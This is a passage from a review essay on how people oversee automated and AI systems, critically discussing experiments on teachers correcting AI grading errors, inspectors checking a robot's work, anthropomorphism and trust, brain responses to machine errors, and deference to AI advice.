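| Fairness | 0.027 | 0.199 | −0.161 | 0.040 |
| Comprehension | −0.008 | 0.328 | −0.138 | 0.043 |

The evidence that perceived intent mattered less than perceived ability and responsibility for harsh errors is thin. Ability and responsibility appeared to mediate the effect of these errors and intent did not, but the 95% interval for intent (−0.020 to 0.135) overlaps with the one for responsibility (0.026 to 0.260). Teachers also tended to rate a grader high or low on everything. Their ratings of fairness and responsibility were so consistent with each other that the correlation must have been around 0.8, yet only responsibility appears to mediate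 the effect of harsh errors. In the lenient case, intent had about as large an indirect effect as ability.

Goulas and colleagues attribute 73% of the effect in the harsh case to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. These shares add up to more than 100% because each comes from a separate calculation and the two perceptions overlap. The researchers also divide by the main estimate of 0.300, which is questionable because the direct and indirect effects in the mediation analysis add up to about 0.34. Dividing by that total would make the shares 64% and 42%.

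A larger problem is that teachers rated the grader after they had finished marking. Goulas and colleagues chose this order so that questions about the grader would not influence the marks. But in a close reading of the paper, the website Silicon Canals points out that teachers who had left the harsh mark alone might then rate the grader highly to justify their decision. The accountability scores in the AI-employee experiment have the same weakness. Asking for the ratings first would remove this problem, but other differences between teachers could still affect both their ratings and their marks, since the researchers randomised only the label and the error. They describe the mediation results as suggestive, and propose experiments that vary the grader's track record to test whether perceived competence changes how teachers correct.

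Perceived intentions may matter more in other settings. In an op-ed for To Vima, Goulas describes an experiment in which Greek high school students received college advice from either a human adviser or an AI. Whether they followed it depended on their trust in the adviser's intentions rather than on its perceived ability. However, the students were deciding whether to follow advice, and the advice contained no planted errors.

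### Did teachers think the AI was more able, or less?

Goulas and colleagues report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, by around two points in the lenient case and by less in the harsh one. Yet they explain the mediation result for harsh errors by saying that the AI label was associated with higher perceived competence, which led teachers to leave the low mark alone. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, repeats both claims, first quoting Megalokonomou that teachers rated AI as "less competent" than a colleague and later attributing their deference to the algorithm's perceived technical ability.

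The arithmetic favours the first claim but undermines the explanation. The indirect effect through ability, 0.218, is the label's effect on rated ability multiplied by the change in the gap for each extra point of rated ability. This product is positive, so if the AI label lowered ability ratings, the gap must narrow as rated ability rises. For example, if the label lowered the rating by exactly one point, each extra point of rated ability would go with a gap 0.218 points narrower. Teachers who thought more highly of the first grader would then have corrected the harsh mark more, which is the opposite of deferring to a grader because it seems competent.

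Teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague, but the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. Goulas and colleagues suggest from this that harshness itself signals competence. Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". But the researchers also report that teachers' ratings of the algorithm did not change with whether the error was harsh or lenient, whereas their ratings of the colleague did. So the gap seems to have narrowed because teachers thought less of a harsh colleague, not because they thought better of a harsh AI. The average ability rating across both labels fits this, since it was lower for harsh marks (0.67) than for lenient ones (1.03).

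Some people give high scores to everything, which would also explain the direction of the association in both cases. A generous teacher would raise the student's mark, bringing it closer to 8 in the harsh case but further from 2 in the lenient case, and would also rate the first grader's ability highly. Higher ability ratings would then go with narrower gaps for harsh errors and wider gaps for lenient ones, even if the ratings had no influence on the marks. The researchers adjusted for each teacher's leniency, but they measured it with one sample exercise, which probably captures only part of it.

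The paper's main tables show only the product of the two estimates, so they cannot resolve this question. The adjustments could in principle have turned a lower ability rating for the AI into a higher one, though this would be surprising in a randomised experiment. Goulas and colleagues have deposited the participant-level data in openICPSR, a public archive, so other researchers can check each estimate separately. For now, the experiment is decent evidence that teachers corrected harsh marks slightly less when the marks were labelled as an AI's, but it does little to show why.

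### Guidance on real and synthetic faces

Every first mark in the Greek experiment was wrong, so a teacher who distrusted all first marks would have seemed very good at catching errors. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using predictions that were right exactly half of the time. They recruited 295 people online to judge whether each of 80 faces was real or synthetic. Forty were photographs of real people and 40 were made by AI. Each face came with a prediction that was said to come from either humans or an AI.

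The label made no detectable difference. Participants classified 67% of the faces correctly with human guidance and 66% with AI guidance. They rejected about 58% of the wrong predictions labelled as human and 55% of those labelled as AI, a difference within the range of chance. They rejected about a quarter of the correct predictions under either label.

Pearson and colleagues also found no significant difference in sensitivity (d′ was 0.94 with human guidance and 0.87 with AI guidance) or in criterion. They define a hit as a correct answer when the guidance was right, and a false alarm as a wrong answer when the guidance was wrong, so d′ measures how well people told good guidance from bad. They interpret it instead as the ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones, which is further from what an overseer does. The published averages are also roughly what the counts of accepted predictions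 would produce.

Participants followed the guidance on about 30 of the 40 faces where it was right and only 17 of the 40 where it was wrong. The paper describes this as strategic use, but people who ignored the guidance completely would show much the same pattern if they could judge faces reasonably well. Someone with the 67% accuracy that an earlier group achieved without guidance would agree with about 27 of the correct predictions and 13 of the wrong ones. The guidance therefore seems to have added around four agreements whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that participants did not use it very strategically.

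Participants who were less worried about AI, for example those who disagreed that it is "sinister", had lower d′ scores. Among those with AI guidance, each point towards less worry on the five-point attitude scale went with a d′ about 0.19 lower. A separate scale of positive attitudes showed no such relationship. Pearson and colleagues found no significant link between attitudes to AI and d′ in the human-guidance group, and suggest that AI guidance may be uniquely able to bias people. To support this, they would need to show that the link differed between the groups, but the main text reports no test of that difference. Participants also completed the attitude questionnaire after judging the faces, so their experience with the guidance may have affected their answers. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) examined similar psychological factors in a much larger experiment, in which 2,784 people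 reviewed AI suggestions.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain why only the Greek one found an effect of the label. Its teachers each made one decision about one mark, and knew little about the grader beyond the label and the error. Pearson's participants saw 80 predictions and, although nobody told them which were wrong, had many chances to notice that the guidance was unreliable. A label may matter less once reviewers have seen enough of a system's work to form their own opinion of it.

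## Inspectors and operators working with robot partners

A factory inspector who checks a robot's work all day sees far more of its output than the Greek teachers saw of their grading algorithm's, and nearly all of that output is correct. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes an experiment that recreated this kind of job in a Berlin laboratory. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone. The researchers told the others they were teamed with Panda, an industrial robot arm, which would inspect each board first and put red marks around the defects it found.

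The images came in four blocks of 80, with 24 defects per block. Panda marked every defect in the first three blocks, which took about an hour. In the last block it missed 5 of the 24, which brought its overall detection rate to 94.8%. Team members found an average of 3.3 of those five (66%), while people working alone, who never saw any marks, found 4.2 (85%).

The size of this gap is very uncertain because each group had only about 20 people and there were only five defects to find. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 1.8 defects. The published p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and the two-sided value would be about 0.06. Scores varied more in the team group, so working after Panda may have affected some people badly and others hardly at all.

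### Looking without seeing

The researchers had expected team members to search less of each board. To measure this, they blurred the images, and participants moved a small square across each one to sharpen the part beneath it. The computer recorded how much of the board each participant uncovered and how long it took. Both groups uncovered around 90% of the area, and both sped up from about 19 seconds per image to about 11. Afterwards, both groups said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task.

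So team members probably moved the square over most of the defects they missed. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch suggest that they were "looking but not seeing", meaning that they brought the right information into view but did not process it well enough to notice what was wrong. They cite an earlier experiment in which people using an automated assistant opened the data that would have exposed its error, missed the error, and had no idea afterwards what the data had been. In another study, most of the pilots looked at the display of the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. The claims manager could likewise open the policy, scroll to the clause and approve the letter without noticing the error, and a log of her clicks would look like that of a careful review.

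The circuit-board experiment did not measure attention, though, and its averages are consistent with other explanations. Team members may have spent longer on boards with red marks and less time on unmarked ones, which would leave their average time unchanged. Or they may have noticed a faint line and decided it was harmless because a robot that had been right for an hour had not marked it. In that case, they saw the defect but needed stronger evidence to report it. The paper gives no false-alarm counts, which would help show whether this happened.

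### A teammate, or a set of reliable marks?

The researchers were looking for social loafing. In classic experiments on this effect, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when others joined in. In a 1993 review of this research, the psychologists Karau and Williams argued that people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their effort to help produce a result they value. Loafing is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what or when the task seems unimportant. It is also more likely when a partner performs well or does the same work, and both conditions hold for an inspector who repeats the checks of a nearly perfect robot.

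The same is true of an inspector who comes after a nearly perfect person. In experiments published by Cymek and Manzey in 2022, people double-checked the quality of chemicals while also doing other tasks. Those who could see a reliable partner's verdicts checked less and missed more defects than people who worked alone. The loafing disappeared when the researchers hid the partner's verdicts. Conte and Jacobs (1997) found a similar effect in document checking in *Redundant systems influences on performance*. The second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one.

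This parallel suggests that Panda's team members eased off because they had a capable partner, but automation complacency would produce the same result. People can rely on accurate marks without thinking of whatever made them as a partner, much as drivers rely on a fuel gauge. In the Berlin experiment, one group had both a robot teammate and its marks, and the other had neither. A third group that saw the same marks but believed they came from a scanner would have helped to separate the two explanations.

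There is little direct evidence that participants saw Panda as a teammate. A partition hid the arm while they worked, and the researchers did not ask whether they felt part of a team. If team members had left part of the job to the robot, they might have reported feeling less responsible, but their responsibility ratings did not differ significantly from those of people working alone.

People can loaf when they share the monitoring of automation. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), 36 people monitored an automated chemical process that never failed, and half of them believed that a human crewmate was monitoring it too. That half fully checked an average of 85 of the automation's 144 decisions, compared with 112 for people who believed they were solely responsible. Both groups supervised the same machine, so complacency about its reliability cannot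 explain the difference. In a later experiment, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, unless they expected feedback on their individual performance. The partner in both experiments was a person, so to show that a robot can have the same effect, researchers would need to replace the crewmate with a robot and leave the rest of the task unchanged.

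The closest version of the circuit-board task with a human partner did not produce the same loss. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search simulated mammograms for the letter E. Some saw marks they believed a human partner had made. The marks showed every target for three blocks and then stopped, which left nine unmarked targets in the last block. These second inspectors found an average of 3.05 of the nine, and people working alone found 3.21, a difference well within the range of chance.

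The mammogram and Panda studies differ too much to show that people check a robot's work less carefully than a person's. In the mammogram task, people working alone missed almost two-thirds of the targets, which left less room for a partner to make things worse. The marks in that task also stopped completely, whereas Panda kept marking most of the defects. The sudden absence of marks may have made the second inspectors more alert, and they did search slightly more of each image in the last block.

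The second inspectors also raised fewer false alarms over the whole experiment, at 0.42 per person compared with 1.58 for people working alone. Cymek suggests that they used a more conservative criterion for marking defects. They may have hesitated to mark something that a reliable colleague had left unmarked. The same hesitation could explain some of the defects that Panda's team members missed, even if they were paying full attention.

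If reliance on the marks caused the loss, the loss should disappear in a shared task without marks. Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020), in *Social Loafing with Robots*, had participants put cotton balls of specified colours into gift bags alongside a human or a robot. Sharing a collection box with the partner did not change how many bags people filled or how many they filled wrongly, although people reported the least effort when they shared the box with the robot. The unchanged performance fits the complacency explanation, but it does not rule out loafing, because participants thought the robot performed worse than the human partner, and people tend to loaf less when their partner is weak.

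In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people steering through a course of rings made more control movements when one teammate was an AI than when all their teammates were human. The AI moved the controls about as often as a human teammate did. The extra movements were associated with worse team performance. The researchers think people were compensating for what they saw as the AI's shortcomings.

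### Eyes, names and job descriptions

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch chose a physical robot because they expected people to see it as more of a social agent than they would software. If social perception affects checking, a robot with a face or a name should affect it more than a bare arm would.

Roesler and Onnasch (2020), in *The Effect of Anthropomorphism and Failure Comprehensibility on Human-Robot Trust*, tested this with 44 people and Sawyer, a one-armed industrial robot with a screen. In one version, the screen showed moving eyes and the instructions introduced the robot as a colleague named Tom, while in the other, the screen showed the manufacturer's logo and the instructions described the robot as a tool. The robot appeared to scan boxes of LEGO bricks before handing them to participants, who assembled the bricks and compared the result with a target board.

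People rated Tom as less reliable than the tool (74 against 83 out of 100), although both versions behaved identically. The design had no detectable effect on how long people took to assemble and check the boards, even though someone who doubts a robot's reliability ought to check its work for longer. Two of the 16 boxes deliberately contained a brick of the wrong colour, either a slightly different grey or bright pink. The published results do not include how many people caught these errors.

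That experiment changed the face and the description together, as did a later one by Onnasch and Hildebrandt (2021), who showed eyes on Sawyer's screen to some people but not others. They studied trust and where people directed their attention. The eyes did not correspond to the arm's movements and appear to have distracted people from the task. In *The robot eyes don't have it*, Pilacinski, Pinto and colleagues (2023) summarise these results as showing that the eyes improved neither people's performance nor their view of the robot.

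Pilacinski and colleagues then kept the robot's description the same and gave it eyes that followed its hand. In virtual reality, 38 people took tools from Baxter, a two-armed robot, with its eyes switched on in some blocks and off in others. The eyes raised trust by only 0.07 points on a five-point scale and made people slower, especially when Baxter stood farther away. The "lower performance" in the paper's title means this slower pace, since people had no errors to catch. Participants' pupils were also narrower when the eyes were on, which the researchers interpret as a sign of less comfortable collaboration. A simpler explanation is that a screen showing eyes may give off more light than a blank one.

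Roesler (2023), in *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, had participants read about the same robot arm, a Panda, as either a colleague named Paul or a tool called PR-5. The 51 participants then worked with the arm to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The arm pointed out each move, and participants carried it out while comparing it with a printed solution. Partway through, the arm indicated a wrong move. For some participants the move was legal but did not match the solution, and for others it broke the rule about larger discs.

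Average trust fell from 85 to 64 out of 100 after the mistake. Neither the description nor the type of mistake detectably changed this drop. Participants found Paul more transparent than PR-5 (3.02 against 2.59 on a four-point scale), although the two robots worked in exactly the same way. A false sense of understanding could lead a reviewer to check the wrong things, but Roesler's experiment could not show this because participants had to press an emergency button after the wrong move. She included this step to make sure everyone noticed the mistake.

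In another of Roesler's results, participants rated the robot's "purpose", a scale meant to capture its motives and benevolence, at 3.05 after the rule-breaking mistake and 3.38 after the legal one. They may have judged what the robot was trying to do partly from the kind of mistake it made. But the result is hard to interpret because they did not find the legal mistake significantly more understandable than the rule-breaking one.

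The humanlike descriptions did not work as intended either. People rated Paul as no more humanlike than PR-5, and Tom as no more humanlike than the tool with the logo. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about names and descriptions, but very little about what happens when people see a robot as humanlike. They were also small, and Roesler recruited fewer people than she had planned.

Other evidence is consistent with this. *Exploring the Effect of Anthropomorphic Design on Trust in Industrial Robots*, a virtual assembly experiment with 65 people, found no significant difference between trust in a humanlike robot and trust in a mechanical one. Roesler also cites a 2021 meta-analysis, of which she was lead author, that found no significant overall effect of humanlike names and descriptions on people's ratings or behaviour. It included far fewer studies of descriptions than of robots'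 appearance, so a small effect remains possible.

### When a humanlike aid gets worse

A humanlike design may help a system keep people's trust after it starts to fail. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which a computer, an avatar or a human gave participants advice that gradually became less reliable. Trust held up better when the adviser was more humanlike, which de Visser and colleagues call trust resilience. This effect was stronger when participants were more uncertain, and it largely disappeared when the advisers also behaved in humanlike ways to repair trust.

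Resilient trust is useful when a good system makes a few errors, because people don't abandon it. If the system has become permanently worse, the same resilience delays the discovery. Suppose an update makes the claims manager's model cite the wrong clause in one letter out of four. She checks 30% of the letters and catches every error in those, so she finds an error about once in every 13 letters the model writes. If she starts checking everything after finding two errors, that will take about 27 letters, and about five wrong ones will have gone out by then. If her trust is more resilient and she needs to find four errors, it will take about 53 letters, and about nine wrong ones will have gone out.

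It is also unclear how general trust resilience is. In a replication, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words, first alone and then again after a recommendation from a human, robot, smart speaker or computer. The accuracy of the recommendations fell from 100% to 67.5%, 50% and finally 0%. Trust declined differently for the four advisers, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. A systematic review, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, likewise concludes that controlled studies since the arrival of generative AI show no clear causal effect of humanlike design on trust. It leaves open whether an effect builds up over months of use, which would matter more to someone who reviews the same system's work every day.

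Trust ratings are at best an indirect guide to whether people accept false information. The thesis *Do not fear your robot overlords* reports two experiments in which people watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement with misleading details, supposedly prepared by a robot. The robot looked human, mechanical or something in between. Its appearance made no difference to how far the statement misled people, even when the researchers drew their attention to how much they trusted the robot.

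*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) measured how well people told good advice from bad. Its 93 participants identified ships through a simulated periscope with help from SAM, a software aid that was right exactly half the time. SAM appeared either as a humanoid robot or as a camera lens. Participants distinguished correct from incorrect advice about equally well in both cases, with a sensitivity (d′) of 3.06 for the humanoid and 2.87 for the lens. The data were about 3.7 times as likely if appearance made no difference as if it did.

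SAM's voice had a much larger effect, but only when it carried information. In one version the pitch rose on whichever part of the advice was wrong, as an unsure speaker's might, and d′ reached 4.54. Participants found a voice with random pitch changes about as humanlike, but their d′ with it was only 2.16, barely above the 2.06 for a monotone. Carter and colleagues conclude that humanlike features help when they give people useful information about likely errors. However, the useful voice identified the errors perfectly, and the researchers had taught participants what it meant. A real system can give only imperfect warnings, and a developer who had a perfect one could use it to stop the errors before they reached a reviewer.

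## Brain responses to mistakes made by people and by machines

A record of where Panda's inspectors looked could not show whether they failed to notice the defects they did not report or noticed them and said nothing, but brain recordings might. When someone sees a mistake, electrodes on the scalp pick up a characteristic change in voltage within about half a second, often before the person has decided whether to report anything. Researchers have used these signals to study whether the brain responds to a machine's mistake in the same way as to a person's.

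### How the brain responds to an error

In electroencephalography (EEG), participants wear a cap of electrodes that measures the voltage on the scalp many times a second. The response to a single event is small compared with the brain's other activity, so researchers line up many trials at the moment of the error and average them.

*Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) describes two main brain signals that people produce after their own mistakes. A negative voltage over the front and middle of the head peaks about 80 milliseconds after a wrong key press. It seems to reflect an automatic comparison between the intended response and the actual one. A positive voltage follows at around 350 milliseconds, further back on the head. Its size depends on whether the person is aware of the error, which makes it more relevant to oversight than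 the negative one.

Watching someone else make a mistake produces similar signals, but they arrive later, presumably because the observer first has to see what the other person did.

### Supervising a person and supervising a system

In *Human or Not Human?*, Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2019) directly compared supervision of a human with supervision of an automated system. Both performed the flanker task, a standard test that requires responding to the direction of one arrowhead while ignoring the arrowheads beside it. The task had an easy version and a difficult one.

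Human and system errors both produced a negative voltage followed by a positive one, but the positive response was smaller after system errors. The researchers had not clearly anticipated this difference and called for replications with other tasks.

In a later paper, *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022) connect the smaller response to complacency, since people who monitor a machine less closely may process its errors less thoroughly. However, surprising events usually produce larger responses, and participants who expected the system to make mistakes would have been less surprised by them. The smaller response could therefore come from people who trusted the system too much to pay attention or who trusted it very little. Asking participants beforehand how often they expected the human and the system to be wrong would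 help separate these explanations.

Errors also produced a weaker response in the difficult version of the task, no matter who made them. This makes the signal less promising for real reviews, where the errors that get through are usually hard to see.

*Coordinating With a Robot Partner Affects Neural Processing Related to Action Monitoring* used a real robot and found a difference in the opposite direction. People tilted a tablet together with a human or a robot arm to keep a virtual ball on a circular track. When the ball suddenly jumped, their brain response 200 to 300 milliseconds later was stronger with the robot. But the experimenters caused the jumps, so this was not a response to the robot's mistakes. People also moved more slowly and more accurately with the robot, perhaps because it was slow and prone to error, and this could have changed how they reacted to the jumps.

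### An algorithm's reputation and its record

De Visser, Beatty and colleagues (2018), in *Learning From the Slips of Others*, varied both what people were told about an algorithm and how well it performed. They analysed data from 19 of the 21 people they recruited. Participants watched four algorithms perform a version of the flanker task. In the cover story, the world's top programmers had written two of the algorithms and poor programmers had written the other two. In each pair, one algorithm was right 90% of the time and the other 60%. Participants saw an arrow and then a light on the left or right that showed the algorithm's choice, so errors were easy to see.

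Both brain signals appeared when the algorithms made mistakes. The later, positive signal averaged 6.3 microvolts for algorithms that were right 90% of the time and 3.6 microvolts for those right 60% of the time. Reliability had no detectable effect on the early signal, and the story about the programmers had no detectable effect on either.

The story did affect trust ratings at first, but once participants had watched each algorithm for one block of trials, their ratings followed its actual performance. In an experiment with real and synthetic faces, Pearson likewise found no effect of the source label among people who saw 80 predictions.

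The stronger response to a reliable algorithm's errors is compatible with inspectors' tendency to miss more errors after a reliable partner. Complacency makes people less likely to notice an error, but a rare error can be very surprising to someone who does notice it. De Visser's participants could hardly miss the mismatch between an arrow pointing left and a light on the right, and every 8 to 24 trials they had to say whether the algorithm's last answer was correct. An inspector who had watched Panda work perfectly for an hour might overlook four defects, showing no response to them, and still respond strongly to a fifth that she noticed.

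The later response was also larger for algorithms that participants trusted more. Reliability alone could produce this correlation, because an algorithm that is usually right earns higher trust ratings and its rare errors are more surprising. The analysis of trust ratings did not adjust for reliability, so it cannot show whether the brain response and trust are connected in any other way. De Visser and colleagues call the correlation direct evidence that awareness of errors is a critical mechanism behind trust, but it is weaker evidence than that.

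The experiment did not include human errors for comparison, although the researchers cite earlier brain imaging in which human and machine errors produced very similar activity in one frontal region. It also did not vary attributed intent. The stories were about the programmers' skill, and the researchers note that they did not assess whether people thought the algorithms were honest or benevolent.

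### Slowing down after a partner's mistake

People also tend to respond more slowly just after seeing an error. Psychologists use this slowing, which can be measured without electrodes, as a sign that someone has been monitoring a partner.

Pfister, Weller and Kunde (2020), in *When Actions Go Awry*, measured brain responses to mistakes in 88 people. Each participant sat in a cubicle and pressed one of four keys. About half a second later, one of four squares on the screen turned green. The researchers told half of the participants that the square showed which key a partner outside the cubicle had pressed, and the other half that the computer had coloured it. In fact, the computer controlled the squares in both groups, and the wrong square turned green in about one trial in eight.

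Participants slowed by 37 milliseconds after what they thought was a partner's error and by 18 milliseconds after what they thought was a malfunction (p = 0.012 for the difference). This suggests that people monitor a person's mistakes more than a machine's, even when the events on the screen are identical. However, participants with a partner also believed they were working together on one task, while those with the computer believed they were working alone. The extra slowing could therefore come from working together rather than from the partner being human.

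Slowing down also probably doesn't make people better overseers. Participants in both groups had to count the errors they saw, and nearly everyone could do so: the researchers excluded only three people from each group for missing more than a fifth of the errors. Participants also made slightly more mistakes of their own just after seeing an error. If they had slowed down to be more careful, they should have made fewer. A reviewer who has just found a bad clause may still be thinking about it while she reads the next letter.

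In *Sharing errors with human and non-human agents*, Musco, Sacheli and colleagues (2025) varied the partner and the shared task separately. They scanned the brains of 26 people and analysed data from 24. Participants took turns with a partner to play musical notes. In some blocks they believed the partner was a person they had met before the scan, and they saw pictures of a hand on a computer mouse. In others they believed the partner was a computer, and a mechanical piston pressed the buttons. The same program generated all of the partner's notes, and half of them were wrong.

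In the shared-goal blocks, the two had to produce a two-note melody, and a wrong note from the partner cost them a point. In the individual blocks, the partner's note had no effect on the participant's score. The researchers measured slowing as a share of each person's usual response time:

slowing = (time after an error − time after a correct note) / average of the two times

| | Human partner | Computer partner |
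|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | 8.6% | 9.8% |
| Individual goals | 3.5% | 3.9% |

Sharing a goal roughly doubled the slowing (p = 0.029), and the kind of partner made no detectable difference. The data were about four times as likely if the kind of partner had no effect as if it had one. This supports the idea that participants in Pfister's experiment slowed more after a partner's errors because they thought they were working together.

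In the scans, a partner's error increased activity in brain regions that monitor actions, but no more with a shared goal than with individual goals. The evidence that a shared goal increases monitoring therefore comes mainly from the slowing. The slowing correlated with activity in regions involved in controlling one's own actions when the goal was shared, and with activity in a region associated with distraction when goals were individual.

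Musco and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell from the pattern of brain activity after an error whether the partner was human or a computer. It was right for 71% of the brain images when the goal was shared, which was significantly better than chance, and for 58% when the goals were individual, which was not. They conclude that the brain encodes the type of partner that made the error only when the goal is shared. But each condition had 48 images, so the classifier got 34 and 28 right, and a difference of six could easily arise by chance.

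Participants were also only half convinced that the human partner was real. They later rated their belief at a median of about 55 out of 100, with a range of 11 to 100. People who suspected that a computer was playing both parts had little reason to react differently to the two partners. The researchers report that belief made no difference in a similar study of theirs, but they agree that a partner who was wrong half the time may have seemed implausible.

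Neszmélyi and Pfister (2025), in *To err is human*, also studied these brain signals in people interacting with human partners and with machines. The paper's subtitle refers to differences in the signals, but Musco and colleagues list it among the studies in which people adjusted their behaviour about equally after human and machine errors. They also list *The Bodily Appearance of a Virtual Partner* (Pesci, Moreau and colleagues, 2025) there, although the partner's appearance affected brain activity. So the brain can distinguish between partners without people visibly changing their behaviour.

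### Shared goals and shared checking

A shared goal increased attention to a partner's errors in the melody task, while the experiments on social loafing found that people who share the job of checking often put in less effort. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. The melody players each had their own note to play, and neither could do the other's part. They also knew which note to expect, so they did not have to search for the error. An inspector who comes after Panda has to search each board for anything the robot missed.

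Having a stake in the result may therefore affect how strongly people react to an error they have seen, and sharing the checking may affect how hard they look for one. If a wrongful refusal would have bad consequences for the claims manager, she may react faster when the model's clause looks odd. If she thinks a colleague in compliance will read the letter after her, she may never look the clause up. An experiment could vary the two influences separately, by penalizing some reviewers for missed errors and telling some that a second person will check.

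In *Error monitoring and performance in human-AI teams*, Perez-Osorio, Steindel and colleagues had people collaborate or compete with an algorithm on the flanker task. Brain signals tracked the algorithm's errors whether people were collaborating or competing, and those who competed responded faster and made fewer errors themselves. The researchers conclude that working with or against an AI resembles doing so with a person, though their conference abstract describes no human partner for comparison.

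### Errors that are harder to see

In a 2022 experiment closer to real supervision than an arrow task, Somon and colleagues had participants watch a simulated aircraft that turned left or right to avoid obstacles, and click "Correct" or "Error" after each decision. The aircraft chose the wrong direction in 40% of trials. In data from 18 people, errors produced smaller voltage responses than correct turns. The researchers had expected larger ones, as in simpler tasks. Errors did increase theta, a slow rhythm of brain activity that other studies have linked to error detection.

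A small voltage response could thus mean that someone has missed an error in the arrow task but noticed one in the aircraft task. Before using such a signal to judge whether reviewers notice mistakes, researchers would have to establish what it looks like in that kind of review by comparing it with the errors people report.

They would also need many errors. De Visser and colleagues had about 43 usable errors per person for each of their more reliable algorithms, and most of the other experiments had the partner err in 40% or 50% of trials. Averaging the responses to Panda's five missed defects would leave mostly noise, so this method could not easily have shown whether the inspectors noticed the defects they failed to mark.

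Some engineers have tried to use the signal without waiting for the person to report an error. De Visser and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched the robot Baxter reach for one of two targets while a computer analysed their EEG. If the computer detected an error response, the arm could switch to the other target in mid-reach. This works because the person watching already knows which target is right. The claims manager usually does not know which clause applies until she opens the policy, so before then a wrong clause number does not trigger an error response.

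## Beliefs about a machine's mind and the mistakes people expect from it

The claims manager doesn't have time to check every letter against the policy, so she has to decide when to trust the model and which letters to check. Her beliefs about the model could influence both decisions. She may defer to it more if she thinks it has a mind, and she may look for its mistakes where a person would make them.

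### Intelligence, feeling and advice

People can credit a machine with some mental capacities and not others. Psychologists who study this usually separate intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, from experience, such as emotions. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults to rate ChatGPT on ten capacities of each kind and to say how conscious they thought it was. The ratings averaged 59 out of 100 for intelligence, 12 for experience and 22 for consciousness.

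The same people answered 40 questions such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants, so the results do not depend on any model's skill. When the advice conflicted with their answer, people switched 58% of the time.

People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often. Among those who thought it had almost no capacity for experience, a 10-point higher intelligence rating went with about 3 percentage points more switching. Higher ratings for experience went with less switching, though the evidence was weaker. People who thought ChatGPT was conscious did not defer to it more. The data were roughly 50 times as likely if belief in its consciousness was unrelated to deference as if the relationship was positive. These people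 did report more trust in its advice in general, which is another reason to measure what reviewers do as well as what they say.

Colombatto and colleagues did not vary these beliefs, so something else, such as a general liking for technology, could explain why some people both rated ChatGPT as intelligent and took its advice. Each question had two possible answers, and the advice was about as accurate as the participants, so switching to it was about as likely to correct an error as to introduce one. Participants' accuracy was 62.7% before the advice and 63.1% after it. The study is therefore better evidence about deference than about missed errors.

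### A robot that disagreed at random

Deference worsened people's judgments much more in the experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile, and they never learned whether they had been right.

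When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the laboratory reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and the 423 in an online version did so 67.3% of the time. They almost never reversed when it agreed. Accuracy fell from 72.1% on first answers to 53.8% after a disagreement in the laboratory, and from 65.0% to 41.3% online.

A rough calculation from the laboratory averages suggests that people gave up about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They could still tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they had more correct answers than wrong ones to lose. The online averages imply the opposite pattern, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's analysis, where people in both experiments were less likely to reverse a correct answer than a wrong one.

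Nobody noticed that the robot was useless, but they had little evidence of it. Someone who is right 72% of the time would disagree with a robot that is right 90% of the time on about 32% of trials (0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.90), or about four trials out of 12, compared with about six for the random robot. A person who feels she is guessing would expect to disagree with a robot half the time, however good it is.

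Making the machine more humanlike did little to increase its influence. In the laboratory, a life-sized humanoid robot influenced people no more than a projection of it did. The online version compared a talking humanoid, a machine with a camera that spoke the same lines, and the same machine giving its verdicts in a text box. People reversed their decisions after 67.9%, 68.9% and 65.1% of disagreements respectively, so conversation seems to have added three or four percentage points and the humanoid body nothing. But the online study was a weak test of humanlikeness, because people rated the humanoid only slightly more humanlike than the text-box machine (2.61 against 2.30 on a five-point scale).

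Judged intelligence was a better predictor of deference. In both experiments, people who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed more of their answers when it disagreed. Online participants also thought the robot was better at the task than they were, rating it 3.78 out of 5 and themselves 2.85. However, they gave these ratings after the task, so the task itself may have influenced them, as with the Greek teachers' ratings of the first grader. In the laboratory, people found the physical robot slightly more intelligent than the projection but did not defer to it more, which is weak evidence against the simple explanation that judging a robot more intelligent makes people defer to it more.

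### "It is clever" and "it means something"

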